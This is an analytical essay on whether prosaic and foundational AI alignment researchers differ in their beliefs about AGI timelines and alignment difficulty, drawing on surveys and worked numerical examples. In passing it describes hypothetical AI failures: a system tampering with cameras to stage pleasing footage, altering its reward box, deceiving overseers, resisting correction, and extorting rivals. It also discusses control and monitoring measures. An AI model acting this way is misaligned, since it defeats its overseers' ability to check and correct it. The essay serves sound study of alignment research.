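# Do Alignment Research Camps Differ in Their Beliefs About Timelines and Difficulty?

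## The two approaches and the beliefs said to divide them

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems reliably do what their builders intend. The problem arises because developers choose a measure of success and train a neural network until it scores well, rather than writing out the behaviour they want. Nanda (2021), in *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape*, describes two ways this can go wrong. The measure may be a poor proxy for what people care about, as gross domestic product is for human prosperity. Or the network may acquire a goal that earned high scores during training but conflicts with the builders' goal in new situations. Evolution, for example, selected people for reproduction, but they now use birth control. Both faults matter more as systems become more capable. Most of the field's worry is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning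 AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, because a system that capable might behave well only until it had enough power to prevent correction.

### Methods and standards

Alignment researchers disagree about where to start. Prosaic alignment is research on aligning AI built by scaling up and refining today's machine learning methods. Foundational researchers seek a theory of agency, goals and reasoning before, or independently of, any particular way of building AI. Here, a "camp" is a group of researchers who share a method, whatever they believe. If the term also covered beliefs, the camps would believe different things by definition.

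Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a typical prosaic project. People compare answers from a language model, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards answers the second rates highly. In 2021, Nanda thought that much of the safety work at industry laboratories consisted of applying such tools to large language models.

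The usual example of foundational research is the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. By Nanda's account, its researchers mostly did "de-confusion", conceptual work on notions such as intelligence and values that the field does not yet understand well enough to build on. This work includes decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Textbook decision theory treats the agent as separate from the world and looks at what its choice causes. This fits a computer program badly, because other parties can copy the program or run it in advance to predict its behavior, so its choice in one place is correlated with choices and predictions elsewhere. What counts as good reasoning for such an agent does not depend on whether it is a neural network. MIRI has since moved on from this research. In its 2025 fundraising appeal, it credited past donations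 with alignment publications, and more recent ones with a technical governance team and a book.

A separate disagreement is about how robust an alignment method must be. Under the worst-case standard, a method must work even if the trained system turns out as badly as is plausible. Under the average-case standard, it must work on the systems that researchers expect training to produce.

Paul Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) is the clearest description of work to the worst-case standard. Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist who had earlier worked on alignment at OpenAI, alternates between proposing a training algorithm and looking for a plausible story in which it produces an AI that deceives people and resists correction. He rejects the algorithm if he finds one such story. In his first example, a simple form of human feedback, a model predicts what a set of cameras will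 record if the AI takes a given action, people rate the predicted footage, and the AI searches for plans whose footage they would rate highly. If the model comes to understand the world better than the raters do, the search may find a plan that tampers with the cameras and stages a pleasing scene. Christiano was not sure this would ever happen, and thought it might take a long time if it did, but he looked for a better algorithm because the story was plausible.

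One of Christiano's later candidates, imitative generalization, restricts training to models of the world that a person can understand, so that the person can check whether the camera footage is accurate. His first failure story for it did not hold up, because it required a computer to simulate in full detail a world that contained the computer itself. He then found a more modest version that did hold up. So even a worst-case story must be consistent with itself and with what people know about machine learning. Christiano put the chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story at 25–50%.

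Black-box evaluation, which tests a model's outward behaviour without examining its inner workings, fits better with the average-case standard. Ajeya Cotra, one of 17 AI safety specialists interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), thought such tests could supply "up to 85% of what we need". She said reverse-engineering the network might in principle supply all of it, but researchers had made no headway on that and might not have enough time. By an average-case standard 85% is a good result, but it will not satisfy someone who expects the dangerous behaviour to be in the remaining 15%.

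Where a research program falls on one distinction does not determine where it falls on the other. Christiano works mostly with pen and paper, but every algorithm he considers is a way of training machine learning systems, so his work is both prosaic and worst-case. Human feedback as companies use it is prosaic and average-case. MIRI combined foundational research with a strong worst-case attitude, which its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky calls "security mindset". Work that is both foundational and average-case is rarer, but John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions comes close. He uses theory to ask whether neural networks tend to learn roughly the concepts that people use, which is a question about what training usually produces. Sorting the field into "theorists" and "experimenters" therefore groups Christiano with MIRI, although they disagree about whether present methods are the right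 thing to study.

Nor does the worst-case standard amount to a forecast. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* compares it with cryptography. A cryptographer who assumes that someone reads every message does not believe that this usually happens. The assumption is convenient, because a scheme that survives it will also work in every easier situation. The same essay allows that some researchers assume the worst because they do expect it, for instance where a misaligned AI would be actively searching for gaps in their precautions, and it complains that people run these reasons together. (The phrase has an unrelated use too: *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* applies it to work on preventing the very worst outcomes, whether or not AI ends up sharing human values.)

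### The explanation from beliefs

People commonly attribute the split between prosaic and foundational research to different beliefs about AGI and alignment. On this account, prosaic researchers expect AGI soon and from present methods, and think alignment is tractable, while foundational researchers expect it later or from different methods, and think alignment is very hard.

Nanda sets out most of the reasoning, listing four beliefs that he thinks often cause disagreements about what to work on. One is whether the field has already found the key insights that AGI needs. If it has, AGI will look like a better version of current systems, and researchers should concentrate on aligning the most powerful systems they have. If insights are still missing, conceptual work and building up the field become more valuable. On timing, he says that de-confusion looks much better if AGI is far off, while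 empirical work "may look better on shorter timelines". On difficulty, he asks whether humanity is fairly safe by default or whether most outcomes are terrible, in which case the field probably needs to slow down and rethink its approaches. The fourth belief is about whether capabilities will rise smoothly or jump. This affects difficulty because, after a sudden jump, there may have been no failures in weaker systems to learn from.

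*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), by Vladimir Nesov, also describes the inference about time, but disputes it. On this view, short timelines seem to leave some research no chance to matter, chiefly decision theory and the wider study of agency, while work on the inner workings of language models could more plausibly find a use soon. Nesov objects that future AI researchers could take up an unfinished theory.

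Neither source is strong evidence of what researchers believe. Nanda had spent about a year trying to enter the field when he wrote, and although more than thirty people gave him feedback, he expected readers to find his categories "reasonable but controversial". He explains why a belief would favour a method, but does not count how many people in each camp hold that belief. He also does not say that a very hard problem calls for foundational theory. The common explanation adds that claim, which needs separate support because someone who thinks alignment is very hard might equally decide to work on slowing AI development.

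If the explanation is right, it should be possible to ask members of both camps what they expect and find three differences.

1. The camps differ in timelines. A timeline is a person's probability distribution over the year in which AGI arrives, usually reported as its median. Prosaic researchers should give earlier medians.
2. The camps differ in expected difficulty, meaning how much work, and of what kind, is needed before a highly capable AI reliably does what its builders intend. Foundational researchers should expect more work, and more of it theoretical.
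3. The camps differ on paradigm continuity, the assumption that AGI will be built with methods much like those used now. Prosaic researchers should accept it more often.

Each of these beliefs is harder to test than it looks. Timelines are comparable only if everyone is predicting the same event. McLean asked about AI that can do roughly 100% of economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a person, which is a more demanding threshold than "most cognitive work", but participants often said they preferred another definition and answered about that one. For paradigm continuity, a researcher's subject matter is a poor guide to what the researcher expects, so anyone surveying researchers has to ask them directly. Of the seven people who told McLean that the first human-level AI would probably resemble present language models, two added that the field should concentrate on that possibility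 however likely it was, because present models are the only ones that anyone can study.

The predictions are also not independent. Someone who thinks present methods are enough has a reason to expect AGI sooner, so the camps could differ on timelines only because they differ on paradigm continuity. And because the explanation allows foundational researchers "more time or a change of methods", short timelines in the foundational camp would count decisively against it only if that camp also expected present methods to produce AGI. If the camps' median timelines differ by a few years while opinion within each camp ranges over decades, beliefs about timelines explain little of the choice of method.

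People who change their method offer another kind of test. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, defended MIRI's early theoretical work to McLean by pointing out that no highly capable general-purpose models existed then to experiment on. Now that such models exist, he thinks the best work is all empirical. He attributes the change to the availability of these models, so his view of how hard alignment is could have stayed the same.

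### Why a risk estimate is a poor measure of difficulty

Surveys often ask for a risk estimate, a stated probability of existential catastrophe from AI that people in the field call p(doom). Joe Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, defined existential risk in a 2022 talk as the risk of an event that could destroy the entire future and all of humanity's potential. It is tempting to read a high estimate as a belief that alignment is hard. But the probability of catastrophe through misaligned AGI is a product of three others:

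P(AGI is built in the period) × P(it is misaligned, given that AGI is built) × P(catastrophe, given misaligned AGI)

Only the middle factor depends much on how difficult alignment is. Suppose three people each estimate the risk for this century, and all three think misalignment would certainly lead to catastrophe.

| Person | AGI this century | Misaligned, given AGI | Catastrophe, given misalignment | Risk estimate |
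|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 45% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 20% |
| C | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1 | 20% |

A and B give the same chance that AGI would be misaligned, but A reports more than twice the risk. B and C report the same risk, although B thinks misalignment is twice as likely as C does. A survey that recorded only the last column would wrongly suggest that A and B disagree about alignment, and would miss the disagreement between B and C.

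People also differ on the final factor, since some expect institutions or other AI systems to contain a misaligned AI. Christiano once gave figures that partly separate these factors. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, counting the chance that alignment succeeds. If he knew that alignment would fail as badly as it could, he would expect to lose close to 100% of the future's value. These are amounts of lost value, so they are not quite a p(doom), but together they imply that he gave total failure a probability of not much more than 20%, and less if milder failures make up part of the expected loss.

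Some risk estimates also include catastrophes unrelated to alignment. Nora Belrose told McLean that she put the chance of AI takeover at around 1% and of a permanent, extreme concentration of wealth and power at around 5%. A single figure covering both would mostly reflect her views on politics and economics.

Even the middle factor is not a clean measure of difficulty, because it depends on how much alignment work people finish before AGI arrives. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* suggests imagining the odds of success as a logistic function, an S-shaped curve, of the gap between progress and difficulty. In symbols, with progress *a* and difficulty *d* in the same units:

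P(misaligned, given AGI) = 1 / (1 + e^(*a* − *d*))

Two people can agree that *d* is 4 and still get different probabilities. One expects AGI late, when *a* will have reached 4, and gets 0.5. The other expects it early, when *a* will be only 2, and gets about 0.88. The curve is an illustration and nobody has measured it, but the direction of the effect does not depend on its exact shape. Short timelines raise a risk estimate both by making AGI more likely within the period and by leaving less time to prepare. People with short timelines may therefore report high risk without thinking alignment is harder than other people do.

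*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* separates difficulty from timelines by measuring difficulty in person-years of effort. It guesses that AI safety takes more effort than making steam engines safe did, and probably less than the Apollo programme, and that the field has done 10–20% of the work. Although this is a fairly moderate view of the difficulty, the essay concludes that the work does not look on track to be finished in time, given its author's timeline for AI that far surpasses people.

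Questions about a single danger can mislead in the opposite direction. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* lowers its estimate from 5–10% to 1–5% for the chance that training a model purely to predict would produce an agent with its own goals. A survey that asked only about this threat would record growing optimism, but the author had never expected most of the difficulty to lie there and still considers alignment as a whole hard.

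## Why beliefs might or might not determine method

A person who chooses research based on a belief about AGI also needs a view of what each kind of research would achieve if the belief were true. Christiano and MIRI both published such views in the mid-2010s, and neither relied much on a forecast.

### Prosaic research without a forecast

Christiano set out his case in November 2016. He defined prosaic AGI as a system that can replicate human behaviour even though its builders discovered nothing fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He claimed only that there was a reasonable chance of prosaic AGI, above 10%. His main reason was that learning algorithms with a lot of data and computing power had done surprisingly well over the previous thirty years, compared with approaches that require an understanding of thought.

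Christiano expected developers to use reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a numerical reward. His example was an automated company trained to maximise its profit. If it were very capable, it might do this by making cheaper widgets, but it might also influence government policy or extort its rivals. Its shareholders would benefit only while they kept control of its hardware and its reward signal. Profit is easy to calculate, but nobody had a reward that represented what the shareholders really wanted. Developers could restrict what such systems do, but anyone who ignored the restrictions would gain an economic advantage, so he thought restrictions alone left a significant risk.

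He also thought that researchers could start straight away. The alignment proposals he knew of depended only weakly on details such as the network's architecture, and he argued that not knowing those details would slow research by only a limited amount. Suppose the right approach depends on one unknown detail, and the most likely possibility has probability *p*. A researcher who works only on that possibility does useful work with probability *p*, so knowing the answer in advance would speed up the research by a factor of at most 1/*p*, which is four if *p* is 0.25. He expected waiting to bring little insight, because prosaic AGI by definition arrives without new ideas about intelligence.

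Christiano also argued that work on aligning prosaic AGI is worthwhile even for people who doubt that AGI will be prosaic. Whatever AGI people build will probably share many techniques with prosaic AGI, so much of the work should carry over. Alignment research also matters more if powerful AI comes soon, which is when it is most likely to be prosaic. He guessed that an hour of work is perhaps ten times as important if AI arrives within 15 years as if it arrives later.

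Christiano's multiplier of 10 matters even to a researcher who gives only a 20% chance to arrival within 15 years. The early case gets a weight of 0.2 × 10 = 2 and the later case gets 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so about 71% of the value of the researcher's work lies in a scenario they think is unlikely. The early case outweighs the later one for anyone who gives it more than a 1 in 11 chance. The researcher with the 20% estimate would report a long median timeline in a survey but still has good reason to prepare for a short one.

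The argument for working on prosaic alignment also doesn't depend on alignment being easy. If it is very easy, researchers should be able to solve it quickly and move on. Some people at MIRI thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that showing this would require ruling out every method anyone could ever devise, and that no existing argument was nearly rigorous enough. He added that strong evidence of infeasibility would be extremely useful, because it would mean that developers could not catch up on alignment after building AGI and would have to coordinate to avoid catastrophe. Pessimists therefore have a reason to work on prosaic alignment, if only to learn why it fails.

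The weakest step in Christiano's argument is the claim that work on aligning prosaic AGI will carry over to other kinds of AGI. He supported it with a general expectation that techniques would be shared, which a reader who doubts prosaic AGI may also doubt. But to accept the argument, a reader only has to give prosaic AGI a moderate chance, and does not need a firm view on when it will come or how hard it will be to align.

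### Theory without a forecast

When MIRI (2015) explained why it put theory first, it also made no strong claims about how quickly AI would surpass people and did not distinguish between types of AI software. Its main premise was that testing is essential but not sufficient for a system smarter than its designers, because a powerful search finds solutions that the designers did not consider.

The essay's example is a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies and selects candidate designs, to produce an oscillating circuit. One solution did not use the built-in capacitors, but instead used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If the experimenters had wanted a circuit that worked anywhere, and had tested it in a simulation without radio waves, they would not have noticed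 the problem.

To decide which theory to develop, MIRI asked what researchers would still be unable to do if the task were far simpler. Imagine a computer the size of Jupiter, and the goal of filling the universe with as much diamond as possible. Unlimited computing power already solves some problems in principle. A program can treat every possible program, up to some length, as a hypothesis about where its observations come from, discard those that conflict with the observations, and choose the action that the rest predict will score best. This works if an indestructible box supplies the score. (If the program can open the box, the best plan may be to alter it so that it always shows the top score.)

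However, the method never examines the contents of its hypotheses, which a diamond-maker would have to do. It would need to find the carbon atoms in its model of the world, count those that form diamond, and keep track of them after discovering that atoms consist of smaller particles. MIRI argued that nobody knew how to write such a program, even with unlimited computing power. Practical AI researchers mostly look for efficient solutions to problems that people can already solve in principle, so MIRI did not expect them to solve this one.

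The essay then cites Claude Shannon's 1950 description of how a computer could play perfect chess. The algorithm was far too slow to run, but practical chess programs approximate its ideas, such as searching a tree of possible moves. Probability theory has likewise helped people build many different systems for handling uncertainty. MIRI concluded that this kind of theory would be useful whatever AGI's architecture and however long AGI took to arrive.

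The examples support the claim about architecture better than the claim about time. MIRI counts forty-six years between Shannon's paper and Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion. If AGI were ten years away, a theory at Shannon's stage could easily come too late to affect its design. MIRI also chose only successful examples, so they can't show how often attempts to found a field on theory fail.

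Both sides thus claim that their results would carry over to an AGI unlike anything they study, so whether AGI comes from the current paradigm matters less than the common explanation implies. They disagree more about how much understanding a safe system requires. Christiano also expected alignment to be easier than MIRI did. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, one of his reasons is that there are several "saving throws", or ways for something else to go right after one thing goes wrong. Another is that many algorithmic problems turn out to be either solvable within a hundred years or provably impossible.

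Christiano also had a different goal from MIRI's. As he described it to AI Impacts, MIRI's standard for success was a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence, while he wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as people were in when they built them. Two researchers with these two goals could agree on every technical fact and still give different answers about how difficult alignment is.

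Christiano and MIRI did differ in how difficult they expected alignment to be, in the direction that the common explanation predicts. But Christiano's 2016 argument would have held without this difference, and the difference did not keep him from later judging algorithms by a worst-case standard. In 2016, MIRI also began a second project, described in its *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, on systems that resemble present-day machine learning.

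### Beliefs in combination

*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, 2019) includes a diagram that links disputed hypotheses to the research each one supports. An arrow means that one thing is evidence for another, or loosely related to it, not that the second follows from the first.

One set of arrows links the belief that current methods will scale to AGI with safety research on machine learning, a link Nanda also makes. Cottier and Shah note that supporters of this research admit much of it could turn out to be irrelevant, but think it is worth doing for the chance that it helps. People who doubt that machine learning will scale may choose foundational research, but so may people who expect it to scale and think only deep insights about intelligence will make the result safe. Cottier and Shah point out that this second position implies that alignment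 is much harder than making AI capable, or has little in common with it. Two people who both expect machine learning to scale can therefore choose different research methods.

In the diagram, difficulty also depends on what sort of system AGI will be. It might be a single agent that pursues a goal without limit. Such an agent could get around each safeguard and hide its intentions until it was too late, so anyone who expects this will want something close to proof that the system is aligned. Cottier and Shah associate this view mostly with MIRI. The alternative they describe is a broad collection of specialised AI services, none of which has long-term goals across many domains. People could watch these services for failures and correct them as they arose.

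Another hypothesis is that corrigibility has a "broad basin", meaning that small errors tend to correct themselves and only a large one leads to disaster. A corrigible AI tries to help its overseer, improves its understanding of what the overseer wants, and makes sure that any systems it builds are aligned too. Some people take the hypothesis as a reason to experiment by building such systems and fixing the mistakes, which assumes that capabilities do not jump suddenly. Others who hope for corrigible AI think that someone must first develop a mathematical theory of preferences, either to be confident that the approach will work or to make it work at all. The same optimistic belief supports both methods, and the people who hold it differ in how vague they find the idea of corrigibility.

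None of the fifteen hypotheses that Cottier and Shah explain is about when AGI will arrive. Both were close to the debate, and they could describe much of the disagreement between foundational and practical research without mentioning timelines. They did not try to cover the whole field, though, so timelines may still be important.

### Whether short timelines rule out theory

Timelines are central to *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025) by Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. He calls it plausible that by 2027 an AI could replace a top researcher at an AI company, and asks what such a company should do if it will not accept a delay of more than three months. To be cautious, he assumes that there will be no major breakthrough in alignment techniques and that AGI will use the same basic architecture and training as current models.

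His first priorities are measures that could be ready in time. He wants companies to keep a model's written reasoning readable and faithful to its real reasons, so that monitors can check it. He wants "control", meaning precautions that hold even if the model is secretly working against its developers. He also asks for better tests and strong security. He ranks fundamental research lower because he considers figuring out the fundamentals first "too risky of a bet".

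The fundamental research Hobbhahn has in mind is mostly empirical. It includes interpretability, which studies what happens inside a network, and scalable oversight, which is about supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check. Both are prosaic, so in his plan short timelines affect the choice between quick and slow prosaic projects. But he also mentions that if AIs will soon be able to carry out experiments, it might make sense for people to do almost nothing but conceptual work now and write a hundred project proposals for the AIs to execute. He says he has not thought this through.

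Nesov defends theory on similar grounds in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*. If people have no unfinished theory to hand over, they will have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Nesov says the argument does not need a significant probability of long timelines.

The replies to Nesov are mostly about whether the hand-over would happen. Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that an AI company's leaders, or AIs they defer to, would decide what its AI researchers work on, so theorists would need to win credibility with those leaders beforehand. John Wentworth thought the leaders were unlikely to matter much, since no company is far ahead and outsiders can use nearly the best models for their own research. Thane Ruthenis doubted that public access would last once models became very useful for cyberattacks, or more valuable to a company for internal use than for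 sale.

Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, accepted that a half-finished paper is better than nothing but guessed that short timelines make such research about ten times less useful. He argued that theory takes time away from monitoring, interpretability and policy, and that a mistaken theory could lead future AIs in the wrong direction. He and Nesov disagree about how useful unfinished research would be, which nobody has measured. Charbel-Raphaël gave no calculation for his factor of ten, and Nesov did not estimate how much value would survive the hand-over.

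Some people accept that time is short but do not conclude that they should switch to quicker projects. *A note about differential technological development* distinguishes parallel work, which many people can do at once, from serial work, in which each step has to wait for the one before. It argues that serial alignment work is the bottleneck, so the response to short timelines should be to avoid shortening them further by advancing AI capabilities, even in exchange for more parallel work.

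A reply to *What's the short timeline plan?* gives a bleaker reason why theorists usually have no plan for short timelines: "they assume that in short timelines, we die". This is a critic's account of their thinking, but it is coherent. A theorist who sees no way to succeed if AGI comes soon may work on the case where it comes later, even if that is unlikely. This theorist's median year for AGI might be the same as Hobbhahn's.

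### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, and serve only to show how beliefs, skill and method fit together. Suppose that one person's career in prosaic research adds 10 percentage points to the chance that AGI goes well if alignment is easy, and 1 point if it is hard. A career in foundational research adds 6 points, but only if alignment is hard and timelines are long. (No individual has that much influence, but only the ratios matter here.) Write *h* for the probability that alignment is hard and *L* for the probability that timelines are long, and treat the two as independent. Let *s* be the person's skill at theory, where 1 is the standard level. The expected gains are:

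Prosaic: 10(1 − *h*) + 1*h* = 10 − 9*h*

Foundational: 6 × *h* × *L* × *s*

| Person | P(hard) | P(long) | Skill at theory | Prosaic gain | Foundational gain | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 5.5 | 1.5 | Prosaic |
| E | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.9 | 3.78 | Foundational |
| F | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.08 | Prosaic |
| G | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1/3 | 1.9 | 1.26 | Prosaic |

F is as pessimistic about alignment as E but should still do prosaic research, because F does not expect theory to be ready in time. Some pessimists do prosaic work. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* was first written for the author's colleagues at Anthropic, a company that develops language models, and is pessimistic even though it considers most current models pretty well aligned.

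G holds the same beliefs as E but should choose the opposite method, because G is worse at theory. Economists would call this comparative advantage. People do best to take the work they are relatively good at, which need not be the work that matters most in the abstract.

Under these formulas, for someone with standard skill and *h* = 0.9, theory becomes the better option once *L* exceeds about 0.35. With the same skill but *h* below 2/3, prosaic research is better however long timelines are. For G, prosaic research is better even if timelines are certain to be long. None of the four results depends on difficulty and timelines being independent. However the two are related, D's gain from theory is at most 3 points, F's at most 1.2 and G's at most 1.4, while E's is at least 3.6.

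F's choice is much more sensitive to the assumed payoffs. In the example, theory has no value under short timelines, which Nesov disputes. If theory kept a tenth of its value there, as Charbel-Raphaël guessed, F's gain from theory would rise from 1.08 to about 1.51, still less than the 1.9 from prosaic research. If it kept a little over 19%, F should switch to theory. F should also switch if prosaic research does nothing when alignment is hard, because the gain from prosaic research then falls to 1.0, slightly below theory's 1.08. In both cases, F's probabilities for difficulty and timelines stay the same. People who agree on those probabilities can still disagree about what research accomplishes, and surveys seldom include questions about that.

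### What a correlation would show

Comparing the camps' median beliefs can miss a belief that determined someone's choice of method. If a survey reached these four people, the three who do prosaic research would give 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 for the probability that alignment is hard, so their median would be 0.9. The one theorist would also give 0.9. The equal medians might suggest that expected difficulty is irrelevant to the choice of method, but D, who gives 0.5, chose prosaic research because of that belief. If D's probability rose to 0.9 and nothing else changed, theory would be worth 2.7 points to D and prosaic research only 1.9.

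A missing correlation between beliefs and method is therefore weak evidence that beliefs do not affect the choice of method, but better evidence that a researcher's beliefs cannot be inferred from their method. To test whether beliefs affect the choice, a survey would have to ask the same people about their timelines, how difficult they expect alignment to be, their training, and what they think each kind of research could achieve.

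Even if a survey found a correlation between researchers' beliefs and their methods, the beliefs might not have come first. Cottier and Shah describe a feedback loop in which thinking of more workable ways to build safe AGI from machine learning gives a person evidence that machine learning scales to AGI. People who work on machine learning are more likely to find such ways, so they may reasonably grow more confident in paradigm continuity. A theorist who spends years on problems without solving them could similarly come to think alignment is harder.

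Motivated reasoning could also lead researchers to adopt beliefs that fit the methods they already use. Charbel-Raphaël suspected that Nesov's argument might be an example, since researchers who have invested in long-term theory naturally look for reasons to continue it under short timelines. The same suspicion applies to people at AI companies, whose jobs are easier to justify if present systems are the right ones to align. These suspicions are not evidence that any particular argument is wrong.

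Skill can also produce a correlation between beliefs and method. MIRI said in 2015 that it selected its researchers for their proficiency in mathematics and computer science. Suppose a talented mathematician joins a theory group to work on its problems, then picks up colleagues' views on timelines and difficulty. A later survey would find that this person's beliefs fit the method well, even though the person adopted those beliefs only after skill had led them to the method.

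These explanations make different predictions. If beliefs lead to methods, newcomers should already differ in their beliefs when they choose a project, and people who revise their timelines should often change what they work on. If the work shapes the beliefs, newcomers to the two camps should start with similar beliefs and diverge with experience. If skill is the main cause, the gap between the camps should be smaller among people with the same training. A survey that questions each person only once, after years in the field, cannot distinguish between these explanations.

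## Surveys of risk estimates by organization

Three surveys between 2020 and 2023 asked people in AI safety for a risk estimate. Two also asked where people worked, and the third covered the staff of a single company. None asked how people did their research. But some organizations have a characteristic method, so differences between organizations could show whether some camps are more pessimistic than others.

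### Bensinger's survey of May 2021

Bensinger (2021), in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, put two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives passed the survey on to colleagues at the AI developers OpenAI and DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and the funder Open Philanthropy. The survey ran for 23 days, and 44 people (about 38%) replied.

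In both questions, respondents estimated the chance that the future will be worth "drastically less" than it might have been. The cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" in question 1 and "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended" in question 2. For question 1, respondents had to compare the real future with one in which people had made a huge effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working on safety for 200 years before AGI. The mean answers to questions 1 and 2 were about 0.3 and 0.4, and the medians were 0.2 and 0.3.

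Although question 1 mentions research, it can understate how difficult a respondent thinks alignment is. Someone who thinks alignment is impossible should give a low answer, because more research would not have prevented the loss. Two respondents gave answers near the median on question 1 but much higher answers on question 2. One answered 0.26 and 0.66, and listed the possibility that alignment is impossible among the reasons for the gap. The other answered 0.2 and 0.9, and explained that technical research is necessary but that many other things are too.

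Question 2 avoids this problem, but like other risk estimates, it also depends on whether people build AGI. One respondent who answered 0.02 put the chance of humans achieving AGI at about 94%, so doubts about AGI had little to do with this person's optimism. Most of the other answers can't be separated into the chance of AGI and the risk if it is built.

In a later discussion of the survey, Bensinger broke down the answers to question 2 by affiliation.

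| Affiliation given | Replies | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| OpenAI | part of the 22 below | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| All named organizations except MIRI | 22 | 0.278 | 0.26 |
| None | 17 | 0.446 | 0.35 |
| Everyone | 44 | 0.40 | 0.3 |

No respondent listed DeepMind as their affiliation, so the survey does not show how one of the largest safety teams compared with the others. DeepMind's team members have since given their views on specific arguments. MIRI's answers were far higher than those of any other group in the table, which fits the prediction that foundational researchers expect alignment to be harder. OpenAI had the lowest mean, and its answers are included in the 0.278 average, so the respondents from FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy must have averaged more than 0.278.

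### How much rests on five people

The five MIRI respondents raise the overall mean from 0.35 to 0.40. They gave 11% of the replies but account for 23% of the sum of the estimates. That sum is about 17.7 for all 44 respondents (5 × 0.8 + 22 × 0.278 + 17 × 0.446) and 13.7 for the 39 outside MIRI.

If the MIRI mean was exactly 0.8, all five respondents put the risk at 60% or more, so the high mean does not come from one extreme answer. A mean of 0.8 implies that the five answers add up to 4. The median was 0.7 and the two highest can't add up to more than 2, so the two lowest must add up to at least 1.3. Neither of those can be above 0.7, so neither can be below 0.6.

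The 17 people who named no employer also had a high mean, 0.446, and may include more MIRI staff. If the group was a mixture of MIRI staff with a mean of 0.8 and other people with a mean of 0.278, about five of the 17 were from MIRI. MIRI would then have supplied about ten of the 44 replies, and the mean for everyone else would be 0.28 rather than 0.35. The high mean could have other explanations. For example, people who had just left OpenAI may have had no employer to name and may have been more worried than those who stayed.

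The low reply rate weakens the comparison between MIRI and the other respondents less than one might expect. Seventeen survey recipients worked at MIRI, so at most twelve of them did not reply. Those twelve would have to average about 0.06 to bring MIRI's true mean down to 0.278. It is hard to believe that MIRI employed five people who put the risk at 60% or higher and twelve who averaged about 6%. The size of the gap is uncertain, but MIRI's researchers were almost certainly more pessimistic than the other respondents.

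Bensinger worked at MIRI and had started the survey after criticising an analysis on a public forum for giving too low a probability to some AI risks. He warned that people who had followed the argument might have anchored on it, or might have wanted to please a surveyor known to consider the risk high. Either effect could have raised everyone's answers, but it would explain the gap between organizations only if it influenced his colleagues more strongly, which is possible. He also checked whether MIRI staff had been more willing to reply, and found that they made up about 15% of the recipients and 19% of the respondents who named an employer.

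The survey also set no threshold for "drastically", so respondents could read the questions differently. Bensinger would have counted the permanent loss of a tenth of humanity's potential, while the usual definition of existential catastrophe requires the loss of most of it. One respondent who answered 0.5 to question 2 thought a narrower reading would lower the answer to about 0.15. Another would have gone from 0.56 to 0.38 by taking the question literally, and a third from 0.96 to 0.85. The largest of these changes, 35 percentage points, is smaller than the 44-point gap between the MIRI and OpenAI medians, but different readings of the question could explain much of the variation among the other respondents.

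The survey also tested a guess Bensinger made in 2017, that at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would see more than a 10% chance that unsolved technical problems would permanently and drastically reduce the value of the future. He thought question 1 was reasonably close to this claim. Of the 19 researchers who named one of these organizations, 11 (58%) gave question 1 more than 10%. Among technical safety researchers, 10 of 15 did. If the 11 include all five people from MIRI, only 6 of the 14 researchers elsewhere gave more than 10%. Bensinger thought opinion had probably shifted since 2017, but he also took the result as a reason to doubt his original claim. He had overestimated how pessimistic these researchers were despite talking to people at their organizations for years, and the common explanation of the camps relies on similar impressions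 of what other researchers believe.

The survey had no question about timelines. Respondents reported whether they had done a lot of technical safety research, a lot of governance or strategy research, or both. Their answers separate technical work from policy work, but a MIRI decision theorist and an OpenAI engineer would tick the same box.

### A survey with lower estimates

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) polled many of the same organizations in August 2020, nine months before Bensinger's survey. It went to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied (56%). A co-author later reported the overall risk estimates. The mean probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 0.23 and the median was 0.1. For a catastrophe within 50 years, the mean was 0.12 and the median was 0.05.

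The median of these estimates was a third of the median answer to Bensinger's question 2. It should have been higher, because Clarke and his colleagues counted any catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently, including those caused by deliberate misuse.

MIRI's share of the respondents explains part of the difference. One of the 43 people who told Clarke's team where they worked was at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's survey. But removing those five lowers Bensinger's mean by 0.05, and the gap between the two surveys is 0.17. The 22 people from other named organizations had a median of 0.26, still well above 0.1.

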